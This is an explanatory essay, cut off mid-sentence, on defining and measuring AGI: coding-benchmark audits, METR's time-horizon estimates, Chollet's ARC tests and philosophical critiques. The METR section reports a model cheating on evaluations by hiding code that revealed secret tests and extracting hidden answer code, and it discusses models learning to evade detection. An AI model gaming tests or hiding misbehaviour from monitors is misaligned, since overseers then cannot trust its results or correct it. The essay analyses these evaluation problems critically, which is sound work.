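By February 2026 the best systems could solve 80.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real bugs in open-source software, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In June, METR (2026) used its standard method to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the software tasks that take a person about 11 hours.

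Neither figure measures breadth directly. Both concern software, where a program can grade much of the work, and both are much less certain than they look. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd describes current AI as superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others. He thinks it clearly doesn't meet one definition of AGI, which is that people would rather hire an AI than a human for almost any job.

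Even so, language models are a counterexample to the strict claim that engineers cannot build an ability they have not specified. These models translate, write programs and answer general-knowledge questions, though their developers never had to specify each of these abilities. The training objective is an exact measure of next-word prediction, but it doesn't describe translation, so a critic cannot count it as a specification of that ability. If training on next-word prediction can produce translation, engineers can get an ability by optimising something that doesn't describe it.

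Someone still has to decide which tasks count, and how well a machine must do them, before the result can be called AGI. The same method also may not reach AGI. Developers have already changed it twice, adding human preferences and then checkable answers to make up for what prediction left out. This is a reason to expect further progress wherever people or programs can judge results quickly and with little effort, but it is weaker evidence about abilities that take a lot of time or effort to judge, such as running a company well for ten years.

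### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. People now apply Goodhart's law to proxies of every kind, usually in a simpler form: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

A test score may combine what a system can do with what it gains from quirks of the test. Suppose system A earns 70 points through ability and 2 through quirks, while system B earns 60 and 25. Anyone who selects by score will choose B, by 85 to 72, although A is more capable. If neither system had exploited the quirks, their scores would have ranked them correctly. As people optimise harder for the score, exploiting quirks often becomes the easiest way to raise it further.

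Proxies can still be useful despite the law, and next-word loss remained a good guide over a very wide range of model sizes. But a proxy's success under light optimisation is poor evidence that it will keep working under heavy optimisation.

### Two faulty coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that programmers had already solved in open-source projects. The system receives a description of the fault and the old code, but not the tests used to check its repair. It passes if the repair succeeds on those tests without breaking anything that worked before. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 after three experts had independently checked each of 1,699 earlier problems.

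In its 2026 audit, OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed to solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). That rate cannot be applied to the whole benchmark, because the audit selected problems the model had trouble with, but the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of the benchmark. A system that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, only slightly above the 80.9% that the best system had reached.

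In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too strict. One problem's tests rejected every repair that lacked a function named "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description didn't mention. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also checked the repair of two others. Such tests break Parnas and Clements's rule that every requirement must be true of all acceptable products. They were based on the repair that a programmer happened to make, so they partly checked for that particular repair.

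The models' training data had also included some of the answers. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of the original problems or repairs. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors thought were almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included the parameter's name and the approximate version of the software that introduced it.

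OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% to be broken, and experienced engineers judged 34.1% to be. Some tests were again too strict, while others were so lax that incomplete repairs could pass.

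If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a score of 80.3% must include passes on at least a third of the broken ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped it after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

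Goodhart's law explains only part of this. The strict tests were faulty before anyone optimised for them, but the faults mattered little while systems failed most problems for ordinary reasons. As the systems improved, the faults accounted for a larger share of the remaining failures. Memorised and copied answers fit the law better because they raise the score without improving the ability being tested. Faulty tests could do more damage in training, where using lax tests as a reward would teach a model to write incomplete repairs.

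### Three time horizons for one model

METR measures a model's "50% time horizon". This is the time people would need for tasks the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

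METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored such attempts:

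| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take people eight hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if the tester leaves those attempts out. The task length at which the model succeeds half the time is therefore below eight hours under the first rule and above eight hours under the other two.

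METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks, so the second interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate is far longer than any task in the test. The lowest puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer points out, so whether the model trails a competitor or is far ahead depends on the scoring rule.

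The standard method seems the most defensible, since a model that cheats on a task has not shown that it can solve it. But the method may underestimate a model that could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. METR concluded from the long-term trend and other scores supplied by OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication, though METR said it changed no conclusions as a result.

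METR was partly reassured by how open the cheating was, because it suggested that OpenAI could detect worse behaviour too. METR said it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to evade detection. Goodhart's law applies to this measure of safety, because training a model to set off fewer alarms can make it behave better or make it hide its behaviour better. For this reason METR welcomed OpenAI's practice of not training against the model's written reasoning.

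### From Los Angeles to the Bay Area

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the pursuit of AGI to driving from Los Angeles to the Bay Area. "The Bay Area" is a vague destination, but it gives a driver in Los Angeles a clear direction. Once the driver is close, they need a more specific destination to know which way to turn.

The geography supports him. From Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Jose are in almost the same direction, so a driver can put off choosing between them for hours. From Fremont, on the eastern side of the bay, San Francisco is to the north-west and San Jose to the south-east. If AGI is like this, developers could make years of progress without a definition and then find they need one.

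An older blog post, *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It’s Near*, uses a holiday in New York in the same way, but argues more boldly that people dispute whether AGI has arrived because it is so close, much as "Let's go to New York" loses its meaning for someone standing in Times Square. One reader objected that disagreement about what the second coming will look like doesn't mean it is near.

A reply used Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Let *p* be the probability of AGI before considering the dispute. Let *V* be the chance of such a dispute without AGI, divided by the chance of one with it. The updated probability is

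1 / (1 + *V*(1 − *p*)/*p*)

If *p* is 10%, the dispute raises the probability to 53% when *V* is 0.1, but only to 18% when *V* is 0.5. The higher value of *V* seems more realistic, because people were already calling AGI ill-defined in 2013 and companies can gain from announcing it early. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that AGI is near.

Irving's comparison doesn't need that conclusion, but it does assume that the proxies all lead in the same direction while the goal is still far off. For tasks involving text, they largely did. Kaplan and colleagues found that as models got better at predicting the kind of text they had trained on, they improved about equally at predicting other kinds. Scores on GPT-3's many benchmarks also tended to rise together as models grew.

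The assumption is much weaker beyond text. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-3 had no experience of the physical world. A lower loss therefore brought it little closer to fixing a car, an ability that some early accounts of AGI included. GPT-3 was also trained on far more text than a person reads in a lifetime. That is a serious shortcoming if intelligence is defined as learning efficiently, even though Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models needed less text than smaller ones to reach the same loss.

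Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, described AGI in 2026 as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas that was useful when every system was far outside it. AI abilities have improved unevenly, so a machine could meet some definitions of AGI long before others. If they had improved smoothly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, a machine might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Toner noted that serious people had already declared AGI achieved, while others expected it to take a decade or more.

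Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to set specific goals and to pursue several different ones. This advice is important when progress towards one definition of AGI doesn't bring the others closer. Judging by the record, researchers have needed it for physical work from the start, but for language tasks only recently.

Irving's driver also has a map showing that the road reaches the destination. AI developers know only that their methods have worked so far, and some goals may need different methods. Toner suggests replacing "AGI" with definite milestones, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Developers could work towards the first mostly with software, but the second would also require robots, power stations and chip factories.

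## Intelligence as efficient learning, and the ARC tests, 2019 to 2026

While OpenAI was scaling up its language models without a definition of general intelligence, Chollet, a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the lack of one was holding the field back. He suggested that engineers had succeeded only at narrow tasks because those were the only goals they could define precisely and measure progress towards. He offered a formal definition of general intelligence and a test based on it.

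### How developers can buy skill

Chollet objected to existing tests mainly because developers can raise a system's skill at a task without making it better at learning. One way is to build in knowledge. If a programmer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution into a program, she has shown her own intelligence, but the program will be useless on a different puzzle. The other way is to add training data. Chollet describes a program that stores the situations it has met, each with a suitable response, and responds to a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, such a program could master any video game while hardly generalising.

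OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days reliable ways to beat it. It could play only a version of the game with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person because nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have learned it using abilities that also work on other tasks. This reasoning doesn't apply to Deep Blue, which started with what its programmers had worked out. Chollet uses this difference to answer a common complaint, known as the "AI effect", that people stop calling an ability intelligent as soon as a machine has it. He thinks the complaint confuses the engineers' intelligence with the program they produced.

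He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

### The formula

Chollet gives two versions of his formula, one for reaching a system's best possible skill and one for reaching a level that is good enough. The second is:

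*I* = average over all tasks *T* of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ Pr(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

- *I* is the system's intelligence over a chosen scope, which is the set of tasks that count.
- *θ* (theta) is the level of skill that counts as solving the task.
- *ω* (omega) is the value that people place on solving it.
- *C* is a curriculum, one possible course of training, and Pr(*C*) is its probability. The sum covers only the courses that bring the system up to *θ*, so a system that sometimes fails to learn loses marks.
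- *GD* is generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1. It is the share of the information in the task's solution that is still missing from the system's initial state and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.
- *P* stands for priors, the share of that information which the system had before training.
- *E* is experience, the amount of new and relevant information that training made available. It can exceed 1, because a slow learner is charged again for information it failed to absorb the first time.

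Suppose three systems all reach the required skill on one task every time, so an ordinary skill test would rank them equally, and that *ω* × *θ* is 1. The first starts with 10% of the solution, needs experience of 0.4 and faces a generalisation difficulty (*GD*) of 0.4, so it scores 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8. The second differs only in learning more slowly. It needs experience of 1.5, so it scores 0.25. The third starts with 90% of the solution built in by its designers, which leaves little to generalise. Its *GD* is only 0.05, and with experience of 0.05 it scores about 0.05.

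Nobody can compute *GD*, *P* or *E* for a real system. All three depend on Kolmogorov complexity, the uncomputable quantity in Legg and Hutter's measure. They also require the shortest program that solves the task, which nobody has for a task such as holding a conversation. People can choose the scope, *θ* and *ω*, and could estimate Pr(*C*) by training a system many times, but they can't compute the fraction that expresses efficiency. Chollet hoped that researchers would use computable approximations. He advised them to compare systems with similar priors, since measuring priors fully would be impractical.

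Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet did not want a universal scale. He thought it "conceptually unsound" to pursue AGI in an absolute sense, because human intelligence is specialised. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points, for example, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. Builders therefore need to choose a target scope and a threshold within it. For the scope, he recommended the range of tasks that matter to humans.

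Chollet agrees on this point with the critics who want a specification, but he didn't supply a complete one. He never listed the human tasks or their values, so the choice of weights remains open. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, also expresses doubt that the everyday idea of intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, though it accepts such learning as a sign of intelligence. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could use, and did not claim to have found the one true definition.

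### A puzzle with falling colours

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI-1), consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few "before" and "after" grids that follow a hidden rule, and the test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid. Here is a very small puzzle in the same style, with a number for each colour and 0 for an empty cell:

```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
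0 3 0    0 0 0     0 0 0    0 0 0     2 0 0    ? ? ?
0 0 0 →  0 0 0     5 0 0 →  0 0 0     4 0 0 →  ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 3 0     0 0 0    5 0 0     0 0 7    ? ? ?
```

The first example fits several rules, such as "turn the grid upside down" or "move everything down two rows". The second example fits neither of these, since turning the grid upside down would leave the 5 in the middle row and moving the 5 down two rows would push it off the grid. "Everything falls to the bottom" fits both examples.

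The test grid adds a difficulty, because the 2 and the 4 are in the same column and cannot both land in the bottom row. Most people would stack them, with the 2 resting on the 4:

```
0 0 0
2 0 0
4 0 7
```

Neither example showed one colour landing on another. A person handles this case by assuming that solid objects don't pass through each other, while a program that copied each colour into the bottom row would lose one of the colours.

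Chollet wanted ARC to rely only on assumptions of this kind, which psychologists believe people have from birth or soon after. He listed four groups: objects hold together and affect each other by contact; some things pursue goals; small quantities can be counted and compared; and shapes have basic geometric features, such as being symmetrical or inside another shape. He acknowledged that psychologists had not settled the list. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of real things.

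The original set had 1,000 puzzles, of which he kept 200 private. Grids could be up to 30 by 30 cells. The score was the percentage of puzzles solved exactly, with three attempts at each test grid.

ARC therefore measures skill instead of calculating Chollet's formula. It tries to hold priors and experience roughly equal by listing the priors it assumes and giving everyone the same few examples. This works only if developers cannot give their systems large amounts of relevant practice beforehand. Chollet tried to prevent such practice by writing the puzzles by hand and keeping some of them secret, but he warned that shortcuts might exist. He also noted that nobody had yet shown that ARC scores predict success at anything else.

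### The first two versions, 2019 to 2026

At first, making language models larger did little to raise ARC scores. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, a paper on the test's second version, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best ARC scores stayed at around 34%. Language models scored much lower, with GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024).

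In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7% on ARC, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. Chollet said it showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that no GPT model had shown before. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles. A post on the forum LessWrong, *arc agi is a genuine agi test but o3 cheated*, objects that people had to arrange this training, so o3 had not worked out by itself how to approach such puzzles. Chollet's 2019 rules let test-takers use the training set, so "cheated" is too strong. But the objection matters for AGI, because nobody can prepare a training set for every new kind of task a general machine might meet.

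A small model offers more direct evidence that developers can achieve skill at ARC through specialized design and training. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch only on ARC data, that solved about 76% of the puzzles in the public evaluation set. Training the model and generating its answers took a little over four hours in total on one graphics processor. By comparison, o3 in its cheaper setting scored 82.8% on 400 public puzzles for $6,677, or about $17 per puzzle, according to Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. Cognizant's researchers designed their model around the structure of the grids, and it probably cannot do anything else. Its score is close to o3's even though it would have little general intelligence by Chollet's definition.

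The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. It has the same format, but its rules involve several steps or require the test-taker to work out what a symbol stands for. People need about 300 seconds for an average puzzle, ten times as long as in the first version. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that Chollet set up with Mike Knoop to run the tests, reported that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. Language models without extended reasoning scored 0%, and reasoning systems scored in the single digits. Cognizant's small model scores about 17%.

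Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored more than 90% on both versions by July 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, suggests that practice on similar puzzles explains some of the progress of leading models. A developer can have a model invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. The foundation found a hint of such practice in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model's written reasoning used ARC's number codes for colours, though the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor ARC. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of its score depended on that material.

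### Counting moves in the third version

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 simple video games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The foundation makes 25 games public and keeps the other 110 for testing. The switch to games follows a suggestion in Chollet's 2019 paper that test-takers should interact with a task and be scored by how much feedback they need to master it.

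The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept a game only if at least two finished it on their first encounter. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean a typical person could finish them all.

A machine's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. For each level of a game, the basic formula is

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

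where *a* is the number of actions the machine took and *h* is roughly the median number among the people who completed the level. If people need 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 would score 1%. The foundation limits the extra credit for beating people, and stops a machine that has used five times the human number.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth has a weight of 5/15. A machine that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A machine that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. A low score can therefore mean that a machine failed to solve the games or that it used too many actions to solve them.

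The score counts only actions that affect the game, so a machine can reason for as long as it likes between moves. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, equates this action efficiency with learning efficiency. In terms of Chollet's formula, the number of actions is a rough stand-in for *E*, the experience a system needs. But a machine may also need few actions because it has practised on many similar games, which would make *P* large, and the score does not separate the two cases. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) similarly objects that being as efficient as a human isn't a definition of good reasoning and leaves open which ability produced the result, though it accepts that comparing action counts is useful.

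### Scores by harness

The foundation at first refused to use any harness for its official scores, arguing that a future AGI would not need people to build special software for each new kind of task. It had also seen that harnesses could make scores misleading. A harness built by researchers at Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. A harness that merely replays human moves scores 100% on the public games.

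In July 2026 OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* challenged the official result for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI used two settings available to its customers, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises older material when the record gets too long. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that harnesses made for the benchmark were not allowed, but general settings that any customer could use were acceptable. In September the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra under both set-ups and published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

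| Date | Test | System | Harness or conditions | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 | Computing costs within $10,000 | 75.7% | Willison |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 | About 172 times the computing power | 87.5% | Willison |
| March 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Public reasoning systems | Launch tests | Below 10% | ARC Prize |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, the competition winner | Competition limits on computing | 24% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
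| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | Above 90% | Alberto |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Opus 4.6 | Official, no added harness | 0.50% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% | The Decoder |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% | The Decoder |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own, with both settings | 38.3% | The Decoder |
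| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | ARC Prize |

Some of these figures are less comparable than they look. OpenAI wrote that its settings "tripled" the score, but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, so the two figures may come from different sets of games. Opus 4.6's launch score also changed, from 0.25% in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* to 0.50% in the foundation's paper of April 2026. The foundation had first compared machines with the second-best of ten people, and its paper uses the median instead, which is easier to match and probably accounts for much of the difference.

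TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two results came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long records. This difference matters more than reasoning effort. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter, 34 points more than its best result on the standard harness. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, who took the test with their memories intact, while the standard harness is fairer for comparing it with other companies' models. A drawback of the adapter is that the foundation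 cannot see the reasoning it preserves.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas the foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Chollet's 2019 paper treated efficiency in computing and energy as separate from efficiency in learning, and the ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't count computing or energy use.

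### Moved goalposts or new samples

ARC Prize said after Astra's result that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that saturating the test (scoring so high that the test no longer separates the best systems) would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

Chollet had given a more practical criterion in December 2024, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. He wrote that people will know AGI has arrived when they can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He did not think o3 met this criterion, because it still failed some very easy tasks.

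A sceptic can say that the standard keeps changing as machines approach it. In 2019 Chollet suggested that a machine with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. When o3 came close, he said that passing the test did not amount to AGI, and a harder version followed. Before the third version launched, ARC Prize expected machines to keep needing more actions than people, even in games they solved. Astra needed fewer actions than people, and ARC Prize now emphasises that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. It is already considering how the next tests might measure open-ended innovation.

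The foundation can reply that the definition has stayed the same and only the sample of tasks has changed. The definition concerns unfamiliar tasks, and a fixed set becomes familiar once developers have studied it. Benchmarks therefore have to be replaced, as Goodhart's law predicts, just as teachers set new exam questions every year. Chollet had also called his 2019 prediction highly speculative and published a list of the test's weaknesses with it.

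The reply is mostly convincing, because the definition and the warnings came before the results. But if each benchmark is only a sample, a low score can show that a machine lacks some human ability, while a perfect score can't establish that it has general intelligence, which is a problem for anyone who wants an acceptance test. Chollet's practical criterion has the same limitation. Finding one task that is easy for people but that the machine can't do shows that AGI has not arrived, but failing to find one may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough.

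The foundation could turn the criterion into an acceptance test by limiting the search. It might give a hundred designers one year to find a task that eight out of ten people can do and the machine can't, and declare that AGI has arrived if they fail. It would also have to decide whether physical tasks such as making coffee count. People would argue about these numbers, but the test would have a definite result.

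Even without such a rule, the time machines take to catch up with each new version gives some indication of how hard it is to find easy tasks that they cannot do. The first version lasted about five years before o3 reached 87.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 90% on the second within 16 months of that test's release, and Astra reached 99.9% on the third in less than six months. The shorter times may also reflect developers working harder on each new version than on the last, and Astra's result depends on the Provider Adapter. Its best run on the standard harness earned less than two-thirds of a full score.

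## The case that AGI cannot be engineered without a specification, and the replies

Some critics argue that the usual methods cannot build AGI, and that no amount of progress on tests such as ARC can lead to it. Others argue that an undefined goal leads to bad research, or that engineers cannot test a machine for safety without knowing what it is for.

### Deutsch on new explanations

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, is certain that AGI is possible. In an Aeon essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argued that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object, including the brain, as closely as anyone likes. Yet he thought that AGI research had made no progress in six decades, because researchers had misunderstood what they needed to build.

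In David Deutsch's view, AGI researchers needed to build something that creates new explanations. The forum post *Creative blocks*, which quotes his essay under its original title, includes his claim that nobody can specify this ability in the way they specify everything else a program does. Another post, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, quotes his main example. A programmer can completely specify a temperature converter because one formula gives the right Fahrenheit value for every Celsius value. But if a client wanted a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity, listing the acceptable explanations would not get the client a new one because, as Deutsch puts it, "you would already have created them yourself".

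His argument has six steps:

1. General intelligence is the ability to create new explanations.
2. To specify a program's task, someone must state which outputs are acceptable.
3. Anyone who lists the acceptable explanations has already created them.
4. So nobody can specify this ability by its outputs.
5. Training a program to do well on tests of its outputs will not produce the ability either.
6. Builders therefore need a theory of how minds create explanations.

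Lines 2 and 3 support line 4 only if a specification has to be a list, and it doesn't. The two clauses for sorting determine the right output for every list of numbers, including lists nobody has written down. A proof-checking program can confirm a proof that no mathematician has thought of. McCarthy's well-defined problems likewise each have a test that can recognise a solution nobody has yet found.

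Deutsch's better defence is Karl Popper's view that there is no criterion of truth, or even of probable truth, for explanations. If so, no program can check an explanation of dark matter as it would check a proof. But physicists still judge one another's explanations, even ones they had never considered, by looking for mistakes and comparing predictions with observations. The argument therefore rules out a formal definition of a good explanation, but not an acceptance test with human judges.

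The argument depends most on line 5, which Deutsch (2019) defends at more length in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. He observes that programmers have improved chess programs since 1948 by restricting them more and more narrowly to moves likely to reach a fixed goal. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also refuse to play, aim for the most interesting position or invent a new game. Deutsch concludes that AGI builders will have to stop setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

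He doesn't expect tests to guide the work either. If a program were improved through conversations with human judges on the internet, its builders would be assuming that the longer a judge stays unsure, the closer the program is to being a person, and he sees no reason to believe that. A test of disobedience would be paradoxical, since failing to turn up might count in a pupil's favor. He thinks people will recognize an AGI when they see one, but he doesn't think this will help them build it.

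Language models are evidence against line 5, since training them to predict the next word gave them abilities that the objective doesn't mention. Deutsch could answer that translating and writing code are not the same as creating explanations. But line 5 would be false if physicists accepted a new explanation of dark matter from a machine trained this way. Until something like that happens, line 5 is a conjecture about what training can produce, and his example of chess programs supports it only weakly because nobody trained them on anything except chess.

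### Evolution had no definition

Natural selection produced human intelligence without a definition of it, a training plan or any aim. This is the simplest reply to the claim that general intelligence cannot arise unless someone first specifies it.

Deutsch's own account of human origins strengthens the reply. He argues that evolution cannot have favoured early humans for their ability to innovate, because for hundreds of thousands of years innovation was so rare that nobody in a typical generation benefited from it. He thinks evolution instead favoured people who could preserve their group's knowledge by copying their elders. To copy something as complicated as lighting a fire, a child has to guess why the adult cuts a groove in the wood and gathers dry kindling. In his account, selection for faithful copying therefore produced minds that could form explanations.

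If this is right, creativity began as a by-product of selection for something else, much as language models learned to translate as a by-product of training to predict text. Deutsch considers letting AGIs evolve from ape-like programs in a virtual world. He rejects the idea because the experiment would cause vast suffering and might end in a culture that suppresses new ideas. These moral and practical objections don't rule out that it could work.

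The reply is of limited use as a guide for engineers. Evolution had billions of years and a whole planet. Its success also doesn't show how likely success was, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Even if intelligent life developed on only one in a trillion of the planets that have life, everyone able to ask how likely that was would live on a planet where evolution had succeeded.

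Deutsch suggested in 2012 that the missing step might be small. He reasoned that since humans can create explanations and chimpanzees can't, the information for doing so must lie in the relatively few differences between their DNA. He thought it plausible that a single idea separates researchers from AGI, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. But those differences act on an ape's brain that evolution had already built, so the remaining step may be small only for someone who can already build an ape's brain.

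### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith reject the possibility that Deutsch takes for granted. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, revised 2025) they argue, in outline:

1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the human brain and nervous system.
2. To engineer a machine with this ability, someone needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour well enough.
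3. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
4. Therefore nobody can engineer AGI.

They call a system complex when new kinds of parts and interactions keep appearing in it, and the effect of each depends on its context and history. In a conversation, for example, someone may coin a word, or make a joke that depends on a remark from an hour ago. Astronomers can predict the planets, by contrast, because the same few forces keep acting on the same bodies. Collecting more data doesn't make a complex system predictable, because its past behaviour is not a representative sample of its future behaviour.

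Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody will ever describe the whole of human intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. This contradicts the Dartmouth conjecture and is a stronger claim than the usual complaint that definitions are missing.

They may well be right about line 3, at least for precise predictions of what a particular person will do. Line 2 is much more doubtful. An engineer who wants a machine to do what people do doesn't have to predict their behavior. IBM's programmers built a machine that beat Kasparov at chess, and they didn't need a model of his brain. People too learn only from the past, yet they cope with jokes they have never heard, so an unrepresentative past doesn't prevent all learning.

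Landgrebe and Smith answer that chess has fixed rules and human life doesn't. In *There Is No Artificial General Intelligence*, first released in 2019, they chose conversation as the decisive case and argued that for mathematical reasons nobody can program a machine to master human dialogue "in its full generality", even with machine learning. GPT-4.5 has since passed for human in five-minute conversations, but this doesn't refute them, because five minutes with a stranger is far from full generality. However, no result could count against them until they say how long the conversation must be, on what subjects and with whom, and critics make the same complaint about AGI.

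### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most precise argument against building AGI. They accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a suitable program exists. They then claim to prove that nobody can find such a program by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

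They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has much better conditions than any real company. Dr Ingenia can draw as many examples of human behaviour as wanted, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or irrelevant details. Any learning method is allowed, including those that nobody has invented yet. The finished program *A* only has to satisfy

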